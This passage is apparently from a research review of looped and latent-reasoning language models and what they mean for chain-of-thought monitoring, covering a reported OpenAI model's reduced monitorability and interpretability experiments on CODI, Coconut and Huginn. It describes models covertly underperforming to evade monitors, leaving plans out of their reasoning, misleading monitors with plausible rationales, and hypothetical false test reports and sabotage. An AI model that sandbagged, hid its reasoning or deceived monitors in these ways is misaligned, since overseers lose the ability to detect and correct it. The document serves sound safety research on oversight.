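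*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines". The word fits a widely shared taboo better than it fits the 2025 statement, which asked developers to weigh such a decision and document it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had a more practical objection, which was that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

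Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the "depth of the computation graph" for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring would probably become harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

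If the figure is right, it rules out the worst interpretations. OpenAI has not published the number of layers in GPT-4, but suppose it was 100. Astra would then have an effective depth of at most 200 layers, or about 1,000 heavy operations, counting five per layer as Arike does. That is a tenth of Arike's threshold for neuralese and a hundredth of Roger's. A model this shallow should still have to write out long reasoning.

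The comparison with GPT-4 is less informative about how much Astra changed from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki's statement would be true if Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep as GPT-4, making Astra four times as deep as Sol. He also didn't say whether OpenAI had trained Astra to work with more loops than it currently runs.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, first reacted with an expletive, but later thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low. He still worried that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Kahn found that several experts were more concerned about the precedent than about Astra itself. Pachocki's figure doesn't resolve that concern, because competitors can copy the technique without the limit.

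### Whether looping hides the chain of thought

Some of the alarm came from confusion about what looping does. Looped reasoning models such as Ouro-Thinking still write out a chain of thought, contrary to Kahn's claim that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is its final answer.

Raschka objects that reusing layers "does not by itself suppress visible chain of thought". Looping adds computation before the next token, as extra layers do in an ordinary model. He accepts that a model with more passes may need fewer written steps, but he would expect the same from a larger ordinary model. On this view, people should focus on how much a model can do between tokens by any means, rather than on looping.

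That seems right for a model with a small, fixed number of loops. The comparison is less reassuring about the future, because loops are much easier to add than layers. To deepen an ordinary model, a company has to train a new one, but Huginn can run twice as many loops as it averaged in training. A company that had trained its model similarly could deepen a deployed system by changing a setting, if the extra loops improved its answers enough to justify the slower responses.

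The objection also assumes that the hidden computation starts again from the bottom at each token, which isn't true of some looped designs. In an ordinary model, each layer's attention can read only what was stored at that layer for earlier tokens, so results from later layers can reach earlier layers only through the text. Huginn has an option that saves memory by letting different loops share the same storage, so an early loop can read what a later loop stored for a previous token.

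Suppose a model with this option runs eight loops per token but can store the records of only four. The fifth loop overwrites the record from the first, so the first loop on the next token reads the record from the previous token's fifth loop and can continue from there. Each token then adds four loops to the longest possible chain of computation, and none of that chain has to pass through the written words. With Huginn's four layers per loop and five operations per layer, each token would add 80 operations, so the chain would reach Arike's threshold of 10,000 after 125 tokens. Geiping and colleagues note that sharing storage makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

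This is an upper limit on what the design allows, and a model might never learn to use it. There is also no evidence that Astra shares storage in this way. If it did, Pachocki's statement would be badly misleading, and other OpenAI researchers also denied that Astra was a neuralese model. But Pachocki did not say whether his figure applied to one token or to a whole response, and for a looped model the two can differ enormously. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the model's opaque serial depth over a complete response.

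### What OpenAI measured in Astra

Two days after the report, OpenAI began releasing Astra and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. In the main tests, Astra did a task while a second model, the monitor, tried to answer a question about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of text.

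Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and sometimes empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap mostly closed, though not on every test. In one exception, a patient's opinion influenced the model's answers to health questions, but the rationale in its chain of thought seemed independent of that opinion.

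Astra was also far better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI gave the models ordinary problems with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. This matters for monitoring because a model that can follow such instructions might also be able to leave a plan out of its chain of thought.

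OpenAI tested this more directly by telling both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

These tests mostly measure what Astra can do when someone instructs it to misbehave. OpenAI also found that monitors did much better when they could see the model's actions, and that Astra still couldn't hide long reasoning. In one experiment, Astra had to work on a coding task while secretly solving a maths problem hard enough to require at least 1,000 tokens of output. It could solve such problems, but a monitor with access to everything always noticed.

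Pachocki had said in general terms that the causes of the decline did not depend on architecture. In the system card, OpenAI makes that claim only about Astra's increased control over its text, saying it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the increase. OpenAI also reports that this increase goes together with a greater ability to solve problems without writing. The card does not similarly rule out architecture as a cause of this second ability, which is the one that looping would be expected to affect.

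### Reasoning without writing in ordinary models

Models can write out less of their reasoning without any change in design if they get better at solving problems in a single pass. Researchers measure this ability with a time horizon. They give the model problems that take people different amounts of time, prevent it from writing out its reasoning, and find how long the problems take people when the model solves half of them.

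The UK AI Security Institute measured this with competition mathematics, and its results appear in Astra's system card. It estimated a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, but warned that Astra's figure might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At those odds, Astra would succeed about 90% of the time on a task where Fable succeeded half the time.

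It is hard to tell how much of this comes from general capability and how much from depth. A June 2026 study of these horizons estimated, using open models, that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon. If that held generally, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, and a modest increase in depth could explain much of the difference between Astra and Sol. But the study gives the exact figure with little confidence, because the models it compared also differed in other ways. Repeating the same layers should also help less than adding new ones. Doubling the depth could still have a large effect, but the calculation doesn't show that looping caused the jump.

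A model that can solve a half-hour maths problem without writing anything may not be able to plan sabotage that way. The institute did not complete any tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent, and said it had not directly tested whether the model evades monitors. For now, the horizons are best read as a sign that models must write for fewer and fewer tasks.

If ordinary models can already do more and more reasoning without writing it out, companies have less need to adopt a deep latent reasoner, and they might switch later or never. But overseers would still be unable to read the unwritten reasoning. OpenAI reports that it is looking into ways to monitor a model's internal vectors as an alternative to its text, which is close to what researchers on latent reasoners are trying to do.

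### What OpenAI has disclosed and promised since

In the system card, OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say where the limit was, and it left open replacing chain-of-thought monitoring with other methods. The promise therefore doesn't rule out a deeper looped model if OpenAI is satisfied with other evidence of safety.

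Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had co-written the 2025 joint statement, which Korbak and Balesni led. Understanding AI reports that they had been pressing inside the company for industry-wide commitments on monitorability, and that Korbak believes he lost his job for raising such concerns. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the decisions had nothing to do with speaking out. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. In an open letter, the three argued that OpenAI and other frontier companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety.

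In November, OpenAI published a fuller study of the causes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey G. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examined how different stages of development affect a model's ability to reason without writing and its control over what it writes, which are two indirect measures of monitorability. Models that predicted text better after pre-training were better at reasoning without writing, and so were models with "some architectural changes". Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

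This qualifies what OpenAI said in September. Architecture may still have had little to do with Astra's control over its text, but OpenAI now includes it among the causes of unwritten reasoning. The summary of the study does not specify whether the changes include looping. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, adds that in some of the tests, models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitors, so the two measures are imperfect guides to the danger. The researchers also call the measures imperfect, but conclude from them that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their text.

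Even keeping the text may not be enough. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British test in which a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not explained the result or given the number of records, so generalising from it would be unwise. Still, it suggests that a plausible rationale can lead a monitor to accept an action it would otherwise have flagged.

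### What "before deployment" can still mean

It is probably too late to prepare tools for models with shallow looping before they are deployed. If the report is accurate, people already use one. Outsiders can develop these tools on Ouro or Nanbeige, but only OpenAI can test whether they work on Astra.

No one has publicly demonstrated deep latent reasoning in a frontier-scale model, either by running hundreds of loops per token or by using Coconut's method to think at length. Two passes seem to have been the best compromise for at least one small model, and feedback between tokens still makes pre-training expensive. These are reasons to think there is still time to prepare, but we can't tell from them how much, and a better training method could remove either obstacle.

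The Astra case gives some idea of how much notice to expect. Outsiders learned of the design from an anonymous source two days before OpenAI began releasing the model. Two days is too short to develop a decoder or to test a monitor on a model with a known fault. A company that has trained a looped model to handle more loops than it normally uses could also deepen the model's reasoning without releasing a new model. Researchers who wait for a company to announce a deep latent reasoner will probably start their work after people are already using it.

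## What probes and interventions find in small latent reasoners

Researchers have tried most of their tools for reading latent reasoners on harmless tasks such as school arithmetic. Arithmetic is useful because they know in advance what correct reasoning contains and can check whether a tool finds it. For example, one problem asks for the final size of a team that starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, after which each member recruits 2 more people. The written solution is 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24. If a latent reasoner solves the problem the same way, 8 and 16 should appear somewhere in its vectors before it writes 24.

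### Finding 8 and 16 in CODI

Cywinski and colleagues used this problem to study the CODI model they had built from Llama 3.2 1B. The model produces six continuous thoughts before it answers. They wrote 20 templates for word problems with two intermediate values and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10 to make 1,000 prompts.

They first used the logit lens, which on the team problem decoded 8 from the third vector and 16 from the fifth. Most of the other words it produced had low probability and made little sense. Over the full set of prompts, it gave the two intermediate values high probability at these positions, even when the model answered incorrectly. It did not find the final result, 24, in any of the thoughts. This fits CODI's training, which leaves out the last written step, so the thoughts never have to contain that result.

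This first result is only correlational, so Cywinski and colleagues turned to activation patching. They overwrote one thought at a time with an average of thoughts from other prompts that had the same intermediate values, an average from prompts with different values, or a random vector. At the third and fifth positions, averages from prompts with different values notably reduced accuracy, while averages from prompts with the same values left it unchanged. The model therefore doesn't break whenever someone replaces a thought, and it doesn't need details of the particular story. (Prompts that share intermediate values may also share their starting numbers, so this control doesn't fully separate "8" from "3 and 5". The lens reading makes 8 more likely.)

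Neither kind of average made a difference at the other positions. Random vectors in the last two positions did no harm, and the model was most accurate when it stopped after five thoughts, although its training always used six.

A fall in accuracy shows only that a replacement did damage, so Cywinski and colleagues also tried to produce particular wrong answers. Suppose the fifth vector holds 16 and the model adds 8 to it. Patching in a vector that holds 20 should then change the answer from 24 to 28. The model almost never gave the predicted answer without a patch, and it gave that answer much more often with the patch than with a random vector. The random vector controls for general disruption, which would be unlikely to produce 28 in particular. The predicted change wasn't very frequent, but the prompt still contained the original numbers, and the patch altered only one vector.

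A final experiment averaged the model's activations on the prompt over 50 versions of each problem, which preserved the type of problem but not its specific numbers. Accuracy fell from 55% to almost zero. Putting back the original thoughts raised it to about 20%. Averaged thoughts worked just as well if they had the same intermediate values, but didn't help if the values were different.

This is good causal evidence that the intermediate values are most of what the thoughts contribute. It also shows that the thoughts alone support less than half of the model's normal accuracy. Cywinski and colleagues saw signs that the model works out some intermediate results, and some final answers, while it reads the prompt. Someone who monitored only the six thoughts would miss that reasoning.

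A follow-up on the same model used a tuned lens, which adds a small trained translator at each layer, and reported finding the final answer in the thoughts where the plain lens had not. For the team problem, however, the post mistakenly gives the final answer as 10 instead of 24, so the tuned lens did not find the answer to this problem. It may have picked up a partial product, since 5 × 2 is 10, or a number that plays no part in the solution. A more useful result was that translators trained on ordinary text worked better than translators trained on CODI's own thoughts, which suggests that the thoughts still resemble the vectors the model uses for text.

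### Storage steps and computation steps

*Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal, Peters and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar investigation of CODI, this time built on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Goyal and colleagues combined attention analysis and probes with interventions on the vectors, and concluded that even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps calculate with them. Their causal evidence was that disturbing the features that represent numbers did the most harm at even steps, and that accuracy jumped after odd steps when they forced the model to answer early.

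This seems to contradict the Llama results, in which 8 and 16 are stored in the third and fifth vectors. Part of the conflict may be a difference in terminology. Each thought is the output of a full pass through the model, so the pass that computes 8 also produces the vector that holds 8. Researchers could reasonably call that step either computation or storage.

Part of the difference may come from how the vectors are counted. The Llama model produces seven, one at the marker that opens the thinking and one in each of the six iterations that follow. If the count starts at 0, the third becomes vector 2 and the fifth becomes vector 4, both even. On this count, both groups found that changing the numbers does the most harm at the same steps. Cywinski and colleagues regarded the two sets of results as largely consistent.

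Someone who later reproduced CODI's attention patterns on GPT-2 could read intermediate values at the odd steps but saw apparently random characters at the even ones. The even steps attended most strongly to the step before them, and later calculations attended to the even steps. The model seems to compute a value in one vector, where the lens can read it, and then copy it into the next vector in a form the lens can't read. If the Llama model did the same, replacing its fourth vector with one from a problem with different values should have hurt its accuracy, but it didn't. The two models may pass numbers along differently. To find out, someone would have to patch every position in both models, numbering the positions the same way.

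If later steps use an unreadable copy of the number, a monitor could read the correct number from one vector and miss a change to that copy.

The alternation may also have little to do with latent reasoning. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, applied the logit lens to CODI on GPT-2 small and compared it with several other models. One model that had learned to write out its reasoning, and had never trained with continuous thoughts, showed a similar alternation when they forced it to use thought positions. Coconut also showed a similar alternation, although the strength and timing of the pattern varied between models.

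In another comparison model, fixed learned vectors replaced Coconut's thoughts, so nothing fed back from one step to the next. The lens found correct intermediate values in this model more often than in CODI. In all the models, the order of the decoded values matched the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps. The patching results still show directly that changing a value can change the answer. But a tidy pattern under the lens is weak evidence for how a latent reasoner works, because the same pattern can appear in a model without the mechanism that is supposed to explain it.

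### Longer chains and shortcuts

The team problem has only two intermediate values. To study longer chains, Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a tiny version of CODI, with three layers and six thoughts, on an artificial task in which every step depends on the one before. The task is to start with the first number, then repeatedly multiply by the next number, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 50. With the numbers 3, 5 and 2 from the team problem, the steps would be 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 and then 16 × 2 + 1 = 33.

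On two-step chains like this, the logit lens recovered the middle value (16 here) from all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 across the thoughts. Probes recovered it almost perfectly. The last number (the 2) was missing from the thoughts. The model moved it directly from the prompt to the position where it produces the answer, and combined it there with the middle value.

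Patching confirmed these two routes. Liang and Pan changed one number in the prompt so that the model answered wrongly, then copied in vectors from a run with the original numbers. When they changed the second number, copying one vector from the marker that opens the thinking could correct every answer. Copying the first thought corrected about 80% of answers, the second about 70%, and later thoughts none. When they changed the last number, copying thoughts never helped, but copying the vector at the answer position could correct every answer.

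They also exchanged vectors between pairs of problems that ended in the same number but had different middle values. The model switched to the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases when they exchanged the vector at the opening marker, 80.1% for the first thought and 71.5% for the second. The rate was only 0.5% for the fifth thought and zero for the sixth. Probes could read the middle value from the fifth and sixth thoughts, even though exchanging those vectors had almost no effect on the answer.

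Changing a single late copy of the value probably has little effect because the model keeps several copies, any one of which can supply it. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to any of the thoughts or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Leaving only the second thought available brought it back to 97%, only the third to 94%, and only the fourth to 80%. An overseer who tried to block a dangerous plan by editing one vector could fail for the same reason.

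On three-step chains, both intermediate values usually appeared, the first early in the thoughts and the second near the end. In some runs, only the second appeared.

In chains of four or more steps, Liang and Pan could read only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, from the model's thoughts, even when the chain had 31 steps. They tried giving the model between 1 and 20 thoughts on the longest chains, and also varied the number of layers, but the thoughts still showed mainly the last values.

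The model could take this shortcut because many steps in the task erase some of the information about earlier steps. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of that information is lost. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose some information, so a model can often do well by tracking a rough summary of the past and the last few steps. When the task used 41 instead of 50, no step lost information, because 41 is prime, and the model needed the whole history. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the last intermediate value could no longer be read from the thoughts.

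Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a second task, built from lookup tables, where they could directly set how much information each step destroyed. This makes it more likely that lost information, rather than some other property of prime numbers, explains the shortcut.

If an investigator finds no chain of intermediate values in a latent reasoner, the model may be reasoning in an alien way, but it may also have found a shortcut or be failing at the task. These explanations are easy to tell apart when the task is known and has an answer key, but they might not be on an open-ended task.

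Liang and Pan's experiments also suggest why CODI is readable. The readable late values remained when they stopped matching the student's vectors to the teacher's, but disappeared when they also removed the teacher's practice at writing out solutions. Practice at writing the steps therefore seems to make the thoughts readable. A latent reasoner that never learned from written solutions might be much harder to interpret, as Cywinski and colleagues also warn.

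### When the answer doesn't need the thoughts

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that researchers should check whether a model needs its thoughts before trying to read them. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, each with six thoughts, on one set of arithmetic problems and two sets of logic problems. The logic problems ask whether something belongs to a category, given a list of statements such as "every cat is a mammal".

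The first test was to end the models' thinking early, after zero to five thoughts, and see whether the answer changed. On the arithmetic problems, all the models needed at least some of their thoughts. On the logic problems, the latent reasoners almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with six, while comparable models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it.

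This is a serious problem for a well-known claim about Coconut. Hao and colleagues found that, on problems of this kind, the first thoughts assign probability to several possible next steps at once, and took this as a sign that the model explores many branches in parallel. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept that the model might search this way while it reads the prompt, or when the thoughts are available, but it evidently doesn't need the thoughts to get the answer. Aswal and colleagues found that the model with fixed learned vectors shows the same spread of probabilities, even though it has no feedback between steps. When they kept Coconut's feedback but mixed up the order of its training stages, the pattern reversed.

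Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer in three ways, as Cywinski and colleagues had done, to separate the effect of the thoughts from that of training on written solutions. With this training, Coconut was exactly as accurate on the logic problems without the thoughts, and CODI was within 0.4 percentage points.

On arithmetic, they found that continuous thoughts improved the accuracy of the CODI version of GPT-2 by 5.9 points, but the CODI version of Llama was 2.4 points more accurate when it answered directly. For Coconut, the difference was less than one point in either direction. Cywinski and colleagues had found that thoughts improved the accuracy of the CODI version of Llama by 4.9 points, after training on a different mixture of problems. It is therefore still unclear how much continuous thoughts help, even on arithmetic, when training is equal.

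How can models need their thoughts on arithmetic in one test and hardly benefit from them in another? The two tests used differently trained models. A model that always thinks before answering may come to rely on its thoughts, while one that also practises answering directly can learn to manage without. The experiments by Aswal and colleagues on GPT-2 small support this explanation. They trained each model separately on arithmetic and on a set of logic problems, then removed the thoughts:

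| Model | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, thoughts removed | Logic, with thoughts | Logic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Fixed learned vectors | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

Ordinary Coconut loses most of its arithmetic ability when its latent thoughts are removed. A version trained on the stages in mixed order, which gave it more varied practice, does better than ordinary Coconut without them. So the need for latent thoughts is a property of the particular trained model, not of arithmetic.

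Removing the thoughts can also miss their influence, because a model may have two ways of reaching an answer and fall back on one when it loses the other. Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in each thought to which the model's answers were most sensitive. On the logic problems, they could delete these directions from Coconut without reducing its accuracy. But strongly amplifying them changed the answers significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that the influence of a thought is a matter of degree. This result calls for some caution because they multiplied the directions by as much as 100, which puts the model into states it would never reach in normal use. Still, a monitor shouldn't ignore a vector just because the model can solve ordinary problems without it.

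### Recovering a written solution

On arithmetic, where the thoughts did matter, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to recover whole solutions from them. They took the ten words closest to each thought under the logit lens, then searched those words for the steps of a solution they already knew, working backwards from the answer. For the team problem, the search would begin at 24 and look for 8 and 16 in earlier thoughts, then for the 8 and 2 that make 16 and the 3 and 5 that make 8. They ran the search both with and without letting it take numbers like 2, 3 and 5 from the question.

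When the search could use the original numbers from the prompt, it found a correct solution behind 93% of the right answers from the Coconut version of GPT-2, and behind 65% to 71% of those from the other three models. Without those numbers, the rate fell to 65% for the Coconut version of GPT-2 and to between 8% and 17% for the others. The other three models evidently store their intermediate results in the latent thoughts but leave the original numbers in the prompt.

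With so many candidate words, a search might find almost any solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions to unrelated problems of the same length. They tried five for each problem and found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time. When the model answered incorrectly, they still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. In these cases, a mistaken line of reasoning was present more strongly than the correct one. A monitor that stopped at the first sensible solution would sometimes report reasoning that the model had not followed.

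An overseer usually won't know the solution in advance, so a second method guesses the steps and then tests them. If a thought reads 16, the method lists the ways of making 16 from earlier values and numbers in the question, such as 8 × 2. It then changes the question. If each member recruits 3 people instead of 2, for example, the same thought should now read 24. The method makes three such changes for each step and counts a solution as verified only if every step passes.

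They tried this on 460 arithmetic problems in which all the numbers were different and each fit in a single token. With the Coconut version of GPT-2, they recovered a verified solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of the three tests, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was as much as 62 points lower. Overall, they report verified solutions for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

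That summary leaves out a large difference between models. CODI gave similar results on GPT-2 and the larger Llama, but with Coconut, moving to Llama reduced the share of verified solutions by up to 49 points. In their more detailed discussion, Dilgren and Wiegreffe say only that they could verify solutions for "nearly a majority" of correct answers. They tested two methods and two sizes of model, which is too few to show how readability changes with size in general.

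The verification step provides stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the question changes the decoded value in the predicted way, which shows that the value depends on the relevant number. But the method never alters the thought, so it can't show that the answer depends on it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they do not claim the model uses the solutions they recover. They compare these solutions to written chains of thought, which can help a monitor even when they don't fully account for the reasoning.

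Because the method finds a solution less often when the model's answer is wrong, Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a missing solution could serve as a warning that an answer is unreliable, perhaps because the model skipped a step. That warning would be useful, and it needs no answer key. But people would most want to read the reasoning behind wrong answers, and the method fails most often on those. The method also works only for arithmetic with whole numbers, because it has to know every operation that could connect one value to the next. Reading other kinds of reasoning would need a more flexible tool, such as a trained decoder.

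### Answers forming in Huginn's loops

Huginn, the looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, never learned to compress written solutions into vectors, so it is a harder test than CODI. If it solved the team problem in the same way, 8 should become prominent in the early loops, then 16, then 24. Lu and colleagues (*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*) looked for this kind of order in simpler problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate value is 6 and the answer is 7. They told Huginn to answer without writing out its steps and ran it for 16 loops.

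In 67 problems that Huginn got right, Lu and colleagues found that the intermediate value and the final answer both rose quickly in rank in the first few loops, but the final answer ranked higher from early on, contrary to the expected order. At around the sixth loop, the two changed places in most of the problems. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate value, but they didn't test this by changing the vectors.

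They also found that the right tool depended on the layer. After the last of the four looped layers, the plain logit lens gave words like "friendships" and "unity", but it gave digits if the same vector first went through Huginn's fixed top layers. After the first looped layer, the plain lens gave digits, and the version with the top layers gave general words like "answer". An investigator using only one lens could conclude that the model was working with numbers or with nothing in particular, depending on the layer.

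What we can learn from this is limited, because a model that can barely solve word problems internally is unlikely to show a clear internal solution. Huginn answered only 19% of the full set of about 2,000 small problems correctly. On the GSM8K word problems, which resemble the team problem, it scored 3.1% with 4 loops and 4.9% with 32, and more loops brought no further gain. When it could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking.

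Two other projects found clearer patterns by tracking the answer instead of the intermediate steps. *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* showed Huginn correcting a digit of the sum 732 + 359 between two loops. It also found that, on a logic question about whether a dog is herbivorous, the probability of the correct answer, "False", grew over the loops. These are single examples, and the evidence is correlational.

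Cui (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, did this more systematically, with 260 four-option questions on facts, definitions, logic and arithmetic, including some designed to mislead. Cui recorded the probability of each option after each of 30 loops. These readings are unusually trustworthy because Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, so its top layers can produce an answer after any of them. The reading after loop 12 is what the model would have answered if it had stopped there, rather than an outside interpretation of a vector.

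Typically, the model first spread probability over several options and then settled tentatively on one. It then either became more confident in that choice or switched to another. When Cui made the task easier, the first phase became 54% shorter. This is causal evidence that difficulty affects how long the model takes to settle, but because Cui changed the task and not the vectors, it doesn't show what happens inside the loops.

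These findings are compatible with the failure to find ordered steps. Huginn may improve a guess at the whole answer over many loops, without completing one step and then the next. In the team problem, the model would represent several candidate totals until 24 became the strongest. A monitor could then see when the model changed its answer, and perhaps which other answers it had considered, but might not find an intermediate result of 8 or 16 to explain why.

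## Translating continuous thoughts into language

The logit lens and probes mostly recover single items from a vector, such as the number 16 or the option a model currently favours. An overseer would often need more. Suppose a latent reasoner is about to tell a user that a failed software test passed. The words closest to its vector might be "test" and "passed", which would fit an honest report equally well. The overseer would need something more like a sentence to distinguish the false report from an honest one.

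Engineers usually train translation software on sentences paired with their translations. No such pairs exist for continuous thoughts, because researchers can record the vectors but don't know what they mean. iter.ca describes the problem as circular, because making labelled examples for a translator would require already knowing how to interpret the vectors.

### Choosing the words that create the same belief

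Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) worked on a version of this problem in *Translating Neuralese*, seven years before Coconut. They trained pairs of small networks to cooperate in games by sending each other vectors. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross a junction without colliding. The cars might constantly send their coordinates or only signal when they enter and leave the junction, and nobody can tell which by looking at the vectors.

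An obvious approach is to record what people say when they play the same game, then pair their words with the vectors that the networks send in the same situations. But a person and a network in the same position may choose to say different things. Andreas and colleagues instead defined the meaning of a message by what a listener could learn from it. If a listener knows when the network tends to send a particular vector, the vector tells the listener how probable each possible situation of the sender is. A human phrase does the same for someone who knows how people use it. The best translation is the phrase that leads to the most similar beliefs, which means the one with the lowest score on this measure:

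q(vector, phrase) = average of KL(belief after the vector ‖ belief after the phrase)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The average is over the contexts in which the network would use the vector. Suppose that, given a vector, the network assigns a 90% probability to the other car being at the junction. A phrase that leads it to assign 85% has a divergence of about 0.01, and one that leads it to assign 40% has a divergence of about 0.55, so the first phrase is the better translation.

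"Translating Neuralese" could instead have chosen the words that make the listener act correctly, but it gives an example in which this requires a false belief. One language has a name for each of three shapes, while the other has only a word for "few sides" and a word for "many sides". The listener must pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. The hexagon is large, but the other many-sided shape is small, so a listener who hears "many" can't know which lever to pull. The only shape with few sides is large, so translating "hexagon" as "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever but misinforms them about the shape. This matters for safety research because a translation can help people work smoothly with a model while giving them false beliefs about it.

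Choosing translations for the accuracy of the beliefs they produce reduces performance only a little, at least in idealised games. Andreas and colleagues proved that if the average divergence is at most *D*, and rewards run from 0 to 1, a rational listener loses at most √(2*D*) in expected reward, or 0.2 when *D* = 0.02.

The method helped most in simple games about naming colours and telling birds apart. In the driving game, a simulated human listener read a translated message and guessed which of two situations the sender had been in. The listener was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations, 45% for the phrases most often used in the same situations, and 77% for messages that people had written.

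The method would need large changes before it could translate a latent reasoner. It chooses from phrases that people have already used in the same game, so it can't compose a new sentence. It also translates a vector by the situation that produced it. If a user asked for secure code and the model planned to sabotage it, the phrase that best conveyed the model's situation might be "the user wants secure code", which would translate an honest plan just as well.

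### A decoder trained on written steps

When latent reasoners learn from written solutions, the steps that their thoughts replaced provide something closer to bilingual data. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses these steps to train a decoder together with the latent reasoner. The decoder is a second language model that receives one thought at a time and is trained to write the corresponding step. If a solution begins 3 + 5 = 8 and continues 8 × 2 = 16, the decoder should write the first equation from the first thought and the second from the next.

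The training objective adds the decoder's errors on these steps to the latent reasoner's errors on the final answer. Corrections pass back through the decoder into the thoughts, so the decoder learns to read them and the latent reasoner learns to produce thoughts that the decoder can read. In CODI, by contrast, nothing ties a particular thought to a particular step.

Wei and colleagues, who were mainly trying to improve accuracy, found that increasing the number of thoughts to five could make Coconut's training collapse, with accuracy falling to 12.5%. In a failed run, the average distance between thoughts was 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a successful one, and the thoughts had lost almost all information about whether to add, subtract or multiply. Training each thought to express its own reasoning step prevented this. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, it raised the accuracy of Coconut on GPT-2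 from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% of a model that wrote out its steps. CODI gained only 0.6 points on GPT-2 but 3.4 on Llama 3.2 1B and 3.0 on Llama 3.1 8B.

The one-billion-parameter Llama was less accurate than plain CODI when it was paired with a more capable decoder of three or eight billion parameters. The paper suggests that this is because two copies of the same model have more compatible internal representations.

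The latent reasoner can answer questions without the decoder, so a developer can discard the decoder after training, but an overseer could keep it to read the thoughts. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which the decoder writes out the intermediate steps. When those steps are correct, the information must be in the thoughts, because the decoder receives nothing else about the problem. But training pushes each thought to contain a written step whether or not the model goes on to use it. A thought might contain the step while the model works out the answer from other information in the vector, or directly from the prompt.

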